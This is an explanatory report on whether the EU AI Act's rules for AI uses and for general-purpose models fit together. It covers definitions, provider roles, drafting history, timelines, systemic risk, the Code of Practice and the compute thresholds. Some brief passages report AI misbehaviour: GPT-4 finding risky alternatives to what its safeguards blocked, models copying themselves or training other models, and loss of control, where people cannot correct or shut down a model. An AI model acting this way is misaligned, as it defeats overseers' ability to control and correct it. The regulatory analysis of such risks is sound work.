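# The EU AI Act's two sets of rules: do its obligations on AI models and on AI uses fit together?

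## What are the AI Act's two sets of rules, and why are there two?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and directly binds companies in all 27 member states, as well as firms elsewhere that put AI products on the European market. Under Article 1, its two aims are to promote the uptake of trustworthy AI and to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. EU lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI (the "Omnibus").

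The Act has one set of rules for AI uses and another for AI models. The use-based rules apply to AI systems, meaning working products and services, and grow stricter with the danger of the use. They impose heavy duties on software that ranks job applicants, for example, but almost none on spam filters. The model rules, in Chapter V (Articles 51 to 56), bind companies that supply general-purpose AI models, the large models inside products such as ChatGPT. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains that obligations on systems depend on the context of use, while obligations on models apply whatever the model's eventual use.

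### Models, systems and the companies behind them

ChatGPT shows the difference between an AI model and an AI system. In early 2023 it ran on the language model GPT-3.5. Such a model consists of parameters, a very large set of numbers adjusted in training, and an architecture, which determines how a computer combines those numbers with an input. OpenAI, which makes both ChatGPT and GPT-3.5, built an interface around the model so that people could chat with it. The Swiss banking-law centre CDBF considers this interface, with the model as its essential component, to be the AI system. Recital 97 (one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles) supports that view, because under it a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. For the same reason, the European Commission regards an AI agent, software that acts on its surroundings as well as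 answering questions, as typically an AI system with a general-purpose model inside.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, contains the definitions now in force. An AI system is a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A general-purpose AI model displays "significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many downstream products. A general-purpose AI system, such as ChatGPT, contains one of these models and can itself serve many purposes.

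The Act does not define "AI model" on its own, although it has a chapter on models. Definitions of models are also less common than definitions of systems across the field. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers, reviewed more than 80 regulatory and policy documents, and counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms against 43 of "AI model". They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and architecture, and that a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

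The boundary has practical consequences. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT under privacy law, partly because OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 on personal data. The service came back after OpenAI added disclosures for users. Sun and colleagues point out that the authority acted against the service, but the data may already have been embedded in the model, which the remedy did not change.

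Three roles matter for both sets of rules. A provider develops a system or a general-purpose model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name, for money or for free. A deployer uses a system professionally. A downstream provider offers a system that incorporates a model, often another company's. If a software firm builds a CV-sorting tool on an OpenAI model and sells the tool to a supermarket chain, OpenAI is the provider of the model, the software firm is the downstream provider, and the supermarket chain is the deployer. The job applicants have no duties under the Act, and neither does someone who uses ChatGPT for private purposes.

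One company can hold several roles at once. The definition of a downstream provider includes firms that build on their own models, so OpenAI is both the provider of its model and the downstream provider of ChatGPT. The European Commission concludes that such a company must comply with the model rules and with any use-based rules that apply to its product.

### The use-based rules

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists four levels of risk for AI systems. The highest level covers practices that Article 5 prohibits. The Commission counts nine, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work or in schools. An employer may not, for instance, use software to infer boredom from workers' faces, except for medical or safety purposes.

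The Omnibus added the ninth prohibition, which applies from 2 December 2026. It covers systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks it by marketing a system for that purpose. A provider also breaks it if the system's design, training or capabilities make such output foreseeable and reproducible, and adequate safeguards are missing. This second test depends on what a system can do, an approach more typical of the model rules.

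The next tier, high-risk AI systems, takes up most of the Act. Article 6 sets out two ways for a system to be high-risk. The first applies when the system is a product covered by the existing EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product already needs an outside safety assessment. The Commission's example is AI in robot-assisted surgery. The second applies to uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas such as education, employment and access to essential services. The CV-sorting tool falls in this group. A system on the Annex III list is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but never if it profiles people. A provider that judges its own system exempt must document that judgement and register the system in an EU database.

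Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, meet quality criteria for training data, keep technical documentation, design for human oversight, and achieve adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Before sale, they must complete a conformity assessment, which formally demonstrates that the system meets these requirements. For most Annex III uses, the provider performs this assessment itself. Some deployers, including public bodies, must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it.

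Systems in the next tier down have transparency duties under Article 50. A customer-service chatbot must make clear that it is a machine unless that is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable way, and deployers must disclose deep fakes. All remaining systems, such as the spam filter, have no specific duties, although every provider and deployer must take some measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. Most systems are in this last group. The Commission estimated in 2021 that no more than 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications would be high-risk (Kutterer, 2024, *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*).

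A system can fall into more than one tier. A chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk and also has to tell applicants that they are talking to a machine. The tier depends mostly on the system's "intended purpose", which the Act defines as the use that the provider intends, as set down in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. This works well for a CV-sorting tool but badly for ChatGPT, which can sort CVs, write poems and explain tax law. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, by the law professors Kaminski and Selbst, observes that general-purpose systems as such belong to none of the risk tiers, and that a framework built around purpose was always likely to break down over them.

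### The model rules

Chapter V works in two steps. Article 53 sets duties for providers of all general-purpose models:

- keep up-to-date technical documentation, covering training, testing and evaluation results, and hand it over on request to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises the model rules, or to national authorities;
- give downstream providers the information they need to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own duties under the Act;
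- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect the wishes of rightsholders who have opted their works out of data mining;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

Providers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights public, are exempt from this requirement and from the first two duties, but not from the two on copyright and training content. These exemptions do not apply if the model poses systemic risk, which is roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

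Article 55 adds four duties for providers of these systemic-risk models:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to provoke dangerous behaviour;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
- track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay;
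- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

A provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets the test for this category. The law presumes that a model meets the test if its training used more than a certain amount of computation. To show that they comply with either list, providers may follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025, or show the Commission that they comply in another adequate way.

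The duty to inform downstream providers is the main link between the two sets of rules. The software firm with the CV-sorting tool needs information about the model inside to write proper documentation for its high-risk system, and the model rules oblige OpenAI to provide it. Kutterer points out that a firm building a high-risk system on a narrow model, one trained for a single task, has no such right to information from the model's provider and must obtain it by contract, although narrow models can have the same faults, such as biased training data. Kutterer finds the reason for this difference somewhat obscure.

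### How the second set came about

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had only use-based rules. It placed most duties on the system provider, much as product law does on the manufacturer. A recital listed suppliers of "pre-trained models" alongside suppliers of software tools and network services, all of whom should cooperate "as appropriate". Kutterer attributes this to the technology the Commission had in mind, mostly models for one task, such as classifying images. A firm building a high-risk system with such a model would obtain whatever information it needed from its supplier.

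The Council, which represents the national governments, changed course more than once. A draft from November 2021, under the Slovenian presidency, explicitly excluded general-purpose AI. In 2022 the French presidency reversed this by adding a title that extended certain high-risk duties to general-purpose systems that might serve high-risk uses. The Council's negotiating position of 6 December 2022 kept that extension but left the details to a later implementing act, which avoided a clash between governments that increasingly disagreed. The duties still depended on high-risk use, and a provider could avoid them by forbidding such uses in its terms.

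OpenAI had released ChatGPT a few days earlier, on 30 November 2022, and by January 2023 it had more than 100 million users. The European Parliament, unlike the Council, had not yet settled its position and could still react. Its text of 14 June 2023 contained an article on "foundation models", the term then used for what the Act now calls general-purpose models. Providers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, involve independent experts, and document the risks they could not remove. Providers of generative models would also have to build in safeguards against illegal output and publish summaries of the copyrighted material they had trained on. Parliament put these rules in the title on high-risk uses, where they fitted poorly.

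For the first time, one of the two legislative chambers wanted to impose duties on every foundation model, regardless of its use. France, Germany and Italy, three of the largest member states, resisted. In November 2023, within weeks of the negotiators' self-imposed deadline, they circulated a joint paper arguing that the risks lie in applications of AI and not in the technology as such. They wanted to keep the 2021 design, in which the law governed applications, and to leave foundation models to mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct, at first without sanctions.

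Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. According to Kutterer, who worked from a leaked compromise text a month later, it took much of its substance from Parliament and its structure from the Council, and borrowed from the EU's laws on online platforms. One of these, the Digital Services Act, has basic duties for all platforms and heavier ones for the very largest. Chapter V follows the same pattern, with documentation duties for all providers and risk management for the top tier. The three governments' preferred instrument survived as the codes of practice in Article 56, though with binding duties and fines behind them.

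There are two sets of rules partly because of timing, as Kaminski and Selbst stress. On their account, the Act's core copies the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common template for the safety of toys, lifts and medical devices. Under that template, a manufacturer shows that its product meets essential requirements, affixes the CE mark, and sells across the Union, while national market surveillance authorities check products already on sale. The template assumes that one company makes a product and another uses it for a known purpose. When ChatGPT upset that assumption, the drafters added provisions to the bill instead of rewriting it. Kaminski and Selbst call the result "a complicated Frankenstein". The new provisions imitate some of the bill's concepts but work differently. General-purpose models undergo no conformity assessment, and the Commission, rather than national authorities,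 oversees them. Articles 40 and 41 still offer a presumption of conformity to those who follow technical standards, which Kaminski and Selbst find odd, since no rule requires the models to undergo a conformity assessment.

Kutterer sees less of a break. Systemic risks by their nature are not tied to any single use, so on this account a law about risk had to cover more than uses once models posing such risks existed. A few duties on a small number of companies also help everyone who builds on their models. I think the two accounts are compatible despite their difference in tone, because the Americans describe how the law works and Kutterer describes the law's purpose. But Kutterer's argument is a reason to regulate models, not a reason to do so inside a product-safety law.

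### Which rules apply, and from when

The two sets also apply from different dates, and the Omnibus has widened the gap. The model duties have applied since 2 August 2025. For the first year the Commission could not enforce them, and the AI Office held what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with providers of the most advanced models, most of whom had signed the Code of Practice. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

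| Date | Use-based rules | Model rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The eight original prohibitions and the AI literacy duty apply | |
| 2 August 2025 | | Duties apply to providers of newly released models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties apply | Commission can investigate and fine |
| 2 December 2026 | Ninth prohibition applies; the duty to mark artificial content reaches systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | |
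| 2 August 2027 | | Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to Annex III uses, such as hiring | |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to Annex I products, such as medical devices | |

The high-risk rules for Annex III uses were due to start in August 2026. They were delayed because the technical standards that tell providers how to comply and the national bodies that supervise and assess providers were late, according to the recitals of the Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Commission had wanted to start the rules only once it had confirmed that standards were ready. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). As a result, the Commission can already enforce the chapter that lawmakers added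 last, while the core of the original proposal waits another year or more.

The two sets of rules also treat older products differently. A model on the market before August 2025 has to comply by August 2027. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply to it is exempt as long as its design does not change significantly. If the system is intended for public authorities, however, it has to comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using an old hiring tool indefinitely, while the provider of an equally old language model must comply by a fixed date.

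### What would make the two sets coherent

Laws often treat different things differently, so such differences are not defects in themselves. Throughout this report, the two sets of rules fit together, or are coherent, if they do not contradict each other, if they treat like risks alike, and if a shared rationale explains them.

The first part is the easiest to meet. It requires that a company with duties under both sets, such as OpenAI, be able to obey all of them at once. Doing similar work twice is expensive, but it does not make the rules contradictory.

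Treating like risks alike is a stricter standard. If two products expose the same people to the same danger, they should carry comparable duties unless there is a good reason for the difference. It should not matter much whether the danger comes from the purpose a company wrote in its instructions or from an ability a model acquired in training.

A shared rationale is a reason from which someone could have worked out both sets of rules. The drafting history cannot supply one. The launch of ChatGPT explains why lawmakers wrote Chapter V when they did, but it does not give Chapter V a justification in common with the rules on uses. Two sets of rules could pass the first test perfectly because they never interact, and fail this one for the same reason.

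## Do the two sets of rules mean the same thing by risk?

Risk is the obvious candidate for a shared rationale, since lawmakers presented the whole Act as risk-based and both sets of rules put the heavy duties on whatever lawmakers classed as dangerous. But the Act has two definitions of risk, both in *Article 3* of the European Commission's online edition. Point 2 defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Point 65 defines systemic risk, a term from the model rules, as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, subject to further conditions.

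The Act's general definition of risk is the one ordinarily used in insurance and product safety. The Act leaves open how to combine the probability and severity of harm, but people usually multiply them. If one CV-sorting tool wrongly rejects 2 in 100 qualified applicants and another 1 in 100, and each wrongful rejection does the same harm, the first tool poses twice the risk.

The use-based rules rely less on this calculation of probability and severity than one might expect. The legal scholar Carey (2025) points out in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act never defines "high-risk". Systems enter that tier through the lists in Annexes I and III, and neither the recitals nor the documents that accompanied the Act explain how lawmakers weighed probability and severity when they chose the eight areas in Annex III. Providers consider the two afterwards, when they have to manage the risks of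 a high-risk system or when they argue that a listed system poses no significant risk. The use-based rules therefore do not fully follow the definition of risk in Article 3(2) either.

### What makes a risk systemic

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as "a risk" that meets three further conditions, so the general definition, which combines the probability and severity of harm, still applies. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the Union market and be able to spread at scale across the value chain, the series of firms from a model's developer to the businesses using products built on it.

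The market impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. In Kutterer's paraphrase of the December 2023 compromise text, a risk needed both reach and harmful effects. The final text joins the two with "or", which makes the definition wider.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, find it strange that the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions the market, since discrimination and mass misinformation matter for reasons other than trade. They trace the mention of the market to the Act's legal basis, the treaty article that lets the EU harmonise national laws to support the internal market, and to the term's origin in finance. EU financial law defines systemic risk as a disruption of the financial system that could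 seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. Hacker and colleagues would delete the market condition, but while it remains they read it broadly, as covering the rights that EU law builds into its market. The condition seems to make little practical difference, because on their account large-scale discrimination has economic effects anyway. Biased hiring software puts the wrong people in jobs, and biased credit scoring cuts some groups off from capital.

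Bank supervisors worry about connections between banks, because one bank's collapse can bring down others that were sound. The AI Act instead ties systemic risk to what a single model can do. Only its condition about the value chain keeps part of the financial meaning, since a fault in one widely used model reaches every product that contains it.

The Digital Services Act uses the same term without these conditions. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have to assess "systemic risks". The law doesn't define the term but lists four groups of risks: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic discourse, elections and public security; and harm to public health and minors, together with gender-based violence. Hacker and colleagues think this works better, because a platform's risks count whether or not its technology is the most advanced,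 and nobody has to show an effect on the market. Critics of the Digital Services Act, however, complain that without a definition, the meaning of the term depends on political pressure and bargaining with the platforms.

### Risks "specific to" the most advanced models

The main difficulty is interpreting the word "specific". It could refer to whole categories of risk, in which case a risk would count only if less advanced models did not pose it at all, and almost nothing would qualify. Kutterer looked at the risks that OpenAI listed when it released GPT-4 in 2023, among them disinformation, bias, help with weapons and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Most had already appeared in smaller predecessors. The new one was that GPT-4, when connected to other systems, could find risky alternatives to what its safeguards blocked.

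At the other extreme, "specific to" could just mean "found in", so any danger from generating text or images would qualify. Hacker and colleagues would like this reading to be right but reject it, because the Commission's model guidelines treat high-impact capabilities as unique to the most advanced models.

They conclude that a risk is specific to the most advanced models if its combined probability and severity are significantly greater in those models than in lesser ones. For example, if an older model gives a little help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon and a new one gives far more, the risk is systemic. This reading is the most convincing because it uses the measure in Article 3(2), so the two definitions work together, and because it agrees with Recital 110, under which systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach.

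It also has the awkward result that a risk about as high in old models as in new ones is not systemic, however high it is. Hallucinations are the clearest case. In one 2024 study that Hacker and colleagues cite, GPT-3.5 hallucinated 40 per cent of the time and GPT-4 29 per cent. It is hard to call a danger specific to the best models if it shrinks as models improve, although a better model's remaining errors may be more persuasive. Another case is software that makes fake nude pictures of real people, which runs well on image models far behind the state of the art. Lawmakers have now dealt with this through a rule on uses, the ninth prohibition. A model can also lose the systemic-risk label when stronger models appear, because it no longer matches the most advanced, even though it is as dangerous as before.

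The two definitions conflict here. Under Article 3(2), two models that are equally likely to cause equally severe harm pose the same risk, but under Article 3(65), that harm can be a systemic risk in one model and not in the other, depending on what the best models at the time can do. There may be good reasons to put heavy duties on only a few developers, who can afford the work and whom a small regulator can supervise. Hacker and colleagues accept such reasons, but object that the drafters wrote a decision about whom to regulate into a definition of where danger comes from. The European Commission partly concedes the point in its explanation of systemic risk, which covers large-scale harm from the most advanced models "or from other models that have an equivalent impact".

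### Does a capable model count automatically?

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model belongs in the systemic-risk class if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Taken alone, this makes high-impact capabilities sufficient for classification. The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) would then not affect which models are classified, and would matter only afterwards, when the provider has to look for systemic risks and reduce them.

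Hacker and colleagues argue that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class only if it has high-impact capabilities and also poses a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. Otherwise, any model among the most advanced would fall into the class, even if it had near-perfect safeguards and endangered nobody.

The European Commission's *Article 52* supports Hacker and colleagues. Under it, a provider may argue that its model, although it meets the capability condition, exceptionally presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics, and so should not be classified as a model with systemic risk. That provision would be pointless if high-impact capabilities always meant systemic risk. The European Commission's *Recital 111* does link the two more closely. In it, systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", and a model with high-impact capabilities should therefore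 count as presenting them. But recitals only help to interpret the articles.

The articles and recitals fit together if high capabilities create a presumption. Under *Recital 112*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a model that meets the threshold for high-impact capabilities "should be presumed" to have systemic risk. So Hacker and colleagues are right that the definition matters, but the provider has the burden of showing that its model falls outside it, and the word "exceptionally" suggests that few will succeed.

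On this reading, the two sets of rules classify in much the same way. Both use an easily checked proxy for risk, a listed use for systems and a level of capability for models, and both let a provider show that the proxy is wrong in its case. But the provider of a listed system makes that judgment itself, while the provider of a model has to convince the Commission.

### Can a model without a fixed use have a level of risk?

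The legal scholar Martin Ebers, whose work Carey builds on, raises the more basic objection that the model rules contradict the Act's own method. Under recital 26, the type and content of the rules should fit the intensity and scope of the risks that AI systems create. Judging how likely and how severe a harm is requires knowing what people will do with the product, but a general-purpose model by definition has no particular use. Ebers argues that nobody can therefore write precise standards for its risks, and that the Act offers only broad interests such as public health and fundamental rights, with no guidance on which dangers to look for or how to reduce them. He adds that "systemic" describes the size of an effect on the market or on society, not the probability of harm. On this view, a risk-based law should regulate applications rather than the technology, as France, Germany and Italy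 wanted in November 2023.

The point about probability looks mistaken, because a systemic risk is still "a risk". The expert-drafted safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) follows this reading. It has signatories interpret its list of risks, where in doubt, in light of the definitions of both "risk" and "systemic risk". According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers then estimate the likelihood and severity of each risk and decide whether the level is acceptable. If it is not, they add safeguards and repeat the process.

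Harm can be estimated from a scenario, without a fixed use, and the Code obliges signatories to write scenarios for every systemic risk they identify. For example, a scenario might involve someone with a little training in biology who asks a model for help making a pathogen. Evaluators can test how much the model improves that person's chances of success, then combine the result with an assumption about how many people would try. The estimate will be rough, but the use-based rules already require something similar, because providers of high-risk systems have to consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose.

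Another argument for rules on models is that some dangers exist before anyone has chosen a use. No company will state in its instructions that a chatbot is for building weapons, so a law that relied on intended purpose would not cover that danger. Thieves could also steal a model before its developer releases it. Similarly, according to Recital 110, systemic risks can arise throughout a model's lifecycle, and they include models copying themselves or training other models.

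The developer is also best placed to find such dangers, because it knows what went into the training data, can test the model before outsiders have access, and can change the model itself. A firm that builds a CV-sorting tool on somebody else's model usually sees only the outputs, and if the developer didn't test the model, hundreds of such firms would have to run the same tests. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114* fits this reasoning, since under it the duties apply whether the developer offers the model by itself or inside a product, and the evaluations should take place particularly before the model first reaches the market.

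Carey also objects that the model rules lose the proportionality of a tiered system because they sort models into only two groups, with or without systemic risk. This objection is weak because AI uses are also classed as either high-risk or not, and because Samwald and colleagues ask for scrutiny in proportion to risk within the systemic-risk group.

A better criticism, made in Khutsishvili's *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* (2025), is that the Act assumes a causal link between capabilities and systemic risk without demonstrating it. Harm also depends on where people deploy a model and which institutions oversee it. Khutsishvili argues that if regulators treat risk as a technical property of the model, they will get technical compliance and miss those conditions. The Code addresses part of this problem. Its signatories accept that they should take into account, as far as they can reasonably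 foresee, the system around the model, the software it may become part of and the computing power available when it runs. But a developer can foresee only some of what thousands of customers will do, and the Act relies on its rules for uses to cover the rest.

These differences are not a contradiction, because both sets of rules look for probable and severe harm. The use-based rules cover what could go wrong when AI is used for a known purpose, while the model rules cover who might abuse a model's abilities or lose control of them.

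### Uncertainty, and who resolves it

Khutsishvili also doubts that anyone can assign probabilities to the harms of such models, and Carey goes furthest. Carey argues that nobody yet knows enough about general-purpose models to state their risks, and that lawmakers responded by making the uncertainty itself a legal category. "High-impact capabilities" refers to whatever the best models can do at the time. The compute presumption is based on the record of past models, and the Commission is supposed to revise it as technology changes. Each provision postpones the decision about which harms the law should prevent. Carey borrows the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's notion of an empty formula, which leaves every problem open while giving the impression that something is happening.

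EU fishing rules illustrate the danger of writing uncertain science into law. They required nets with a mesh that let small fish escape, because scientists believed this would protect the stock. Experts later questioned the policy, since catching the large fish left behind a stock less able to produce large fish. Carey does not conclude that the EU should leave models unregulated, and accepts that detailed rules have the opposite fault of being too rigid.

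Samwald and colleagues acknowledge the uncertainty. For risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess, they invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific evidence is no reason to wait, and signatories agree to extrapolate from current adoption rates and research trends. Article 3(2) reflects a different approach, in which someone should estimate the risk first and act afterwards. But EU food and environmental law has long combined the two, and a law can reasonably apply one to a new hiring tool and the other to a new frontier model.

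Carey's second complaint is that the companies that create the risk help to define it, because the Act leaves the details to a code of practice and to the developers' own assessments. Carey expects these companies to favour risks that engineers can measure. This complaint overstates the companies' role in drafting the Code. AI companies were among the more than a thousand stakeholders who took part in the consultation, but the chairs and vice-chairs who led the work on the safety chapter describe themselves, in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, as independent experts appointed by the Commission.

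The complaint is stronger on how much risk is acceptable. Under the Code, each company writes its own safety framework, in which it sets levels of risk and explains which ones it considers acceptable and why. The AI Office receives the full framework within five business days of its confirmation and can object. Providers of most Annex III systems also assess themselves, but against requirements that lawmakers wrote into the Act, whereas a model developer proposes its own standard.

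### What the Code put on the list

Most of the concrete meaning of "systemic risk" now comes from the Code. A signatory identifies risks in two ways. It draws up a list of possible risks from five broad types (public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole), studies their nature and sources, and keeps those that it finds to be systemic. And in every case it has to assess four "specified" risks:

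- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, for instance when a model makes such weapons easier to develop;
- loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, when a model helps attackers to find or exploit weaknesses in computer systems;
- harmful manipulation, when a model distorts what people believe or do.

According to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, companies should go through the process for each major decision, such as releasing a model or starting a large training run.

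Fundamental rights were harder to get into the Code. Article 3(65) lists them with public security, and Recital 110 mentions harmful bias and discrimination alongside weapons and cyberattacks. Yet in the third draft, from March 2025, they appeared only in an appendix of other risks for "potential consideration". The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group, objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the Act expressly covers such risks. In a joint letter that CDT (2025) published the same month, civil-society organisations warned that the draft included rights for information only, when it should have told companies where to start looking for risks. Carey also cites this draft as evidence that measurable risks were crowding out the others.

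The final Code of July 2025 partly accommodated them. Companies now have to consider fundamental rights when they draw up their list of risks, but rights are still not among the four risks they must always assess. Hacker and colleagues call this a significant gap and doubt whether companies or the AI Office will pay much attention to discrimination in practice.

A company could also argue that discrimination fails the test because it isn't specific to advanced models. The evidence is mixed. Some training methods reduce open bias in larger models, but hidden bias seems to grow with size in the Llama and GPT families. Hacker and colleagues conclude that large-scale discrimination does meet the test, partly because the most advanced models are the most widely used. This argument relies on reach, so it fits Recital 110, which mentions reach and capabilities together, better than a definition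 that requires the risk to be specific to capabilities.

The four specified risks therefore reflect a choice about purpose that the definition does not require. Most of them concern disasters that could harm many people at once. A law may well prioritize such disasters in its rules for a handful of developers and protect job applicants through its rules on hiring software. But the legislators ranked fundamental rights equally with public security in Article 3(65), and the drafters of the Code ranked those rights lower.

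## Does training compute pick out the right models?

For now, whether a general-purpose model is classed as having systemic risk depends mainly on how much computation was used to train it. Under Article 51(2), the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, such as one multiplication of two decimal numbers, and 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. The figure is a total for the whole of training, not a rate per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used in AI data centres, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, a developer would need about 1,000 such chips for a year to reach the threshold.

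The main appeal of training compute is that a company can calculate it for itself. But it measures an input to the model, whereas whether a model belongs in the class depends on its capabilities.

### What counts towards the total

Recital 111 covers all computation meant to improve a model before deployment, and names three kinds. Pre-training is the long first run, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text or other data. Fine-tuning is later, shorter training that adapts the model, for instance to follow instructions. Synthetic data generation uses a model to write training material. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025, "the model guidelines") ask providers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

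| Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the parameters | Testing, such as evaluations and red-teaming |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public | Generating synthetic data that anyone can access |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Training a larger "parent" model from which this one learns |
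| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during fine-tuning |
| | Research experiments that only teach the developers something |

The total also includes compute spent generating samples that are then discarded, so if a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts.

Providers may estimate the total by any method that they judge accurate to within 30 per cent. One common method multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their top speed and the share of that speed they reached. The other works from the model's design. The tolerance matters only near the threshold, where a reported 8 × 10^24 could mean a true figure of 10.4 × 10^24, which is above it. But the tolerance is tight, because the two methods often differ by more than 30 per cent. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025),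 a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared them on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average.

These guidelines appear to be the current ones. The Commission's text is dated 18 July 2025. A law-firm update on Mondaq (2026) dates guidelines on general-purpose AI to 18 July 2026, but that is probably a mistake in the year rather than a sign of a revision.

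### A model on each side of the line

Multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words), then by six, gives a good estimate of training compute for most large language models. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The model first processes the token, which takes about two, and the training program then works backwards to find how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more.

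Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is below the line. Now take 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, roughly the figures for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is almost four times the limit. A more detailed calculation for the Llama model by Erben and colleagues gave 4.06 × 10^25, only about 6 per cent more.

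The provider of the smaller model has the basic duties in Article 53, on documentation, copyright and training content. It does not have to notify the Commission, but it should keep counting compute, because later training adds to the total. Even heavy fine-tuning would probably not take the total over the threshold. DeepSeek used about a fifth of the compute for its R1 model on training after pre-training. If the provider of the 70-billion-parameter model used the same share, its total would be about 7.9 × 10^24.

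The provider of the larger model has to notify the European Commission, and the two-week deadline can start before training begins. Companies allocate computing power in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before they start pre-training. The heavier duties in Article 55 also apply, even while the Commission considers any argument that the model poses no systemic risk. But Meta has until August 2027 to comply for Llama 3.1, because it published that model in 2024.

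### The lower line at 10^23 FLOP

The Commission also uses compute to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. The Act's definition sets no measure of how general or competent a model has to be, but Recital 98 suggests that models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should qualify. The Commission combined size and data into one number, training compute. It treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. For this threshold, providers count only the compute that directly updates the parameters.

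To set the figure, the Commission estimated the compute used to train eight models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters. The estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 floating-point operations. An earlier draft had a lower figure, partly because its examples included small models that academic groups and non-profits had trained for research. The Commission decided that such models were not typical of what the Act should cover.

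A model's capabilities override this figure in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech meets the criterion, because it generates text, but the Commission does not regard it as general-purpose. A model below 10^23 FLOP can still qualify if it is exceptionally versatile. The two thresholds also differ in legal force. The upper one is in the Act and shifts the burden of proof to the provider. The lower one is only an "indicative criterion" in guidelines that do not bind providers, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

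### The case for counting compute

In 2024, the EU adopted its compute threshold, and a US executive order then in force set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. Heim and Koessler argued soon after that training compute was the best first filter for models. Developers can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. Outsiders such as cloud companies can check the figure without seeing trade secrets. And because compute is expensive, a high threshold spares small firms.

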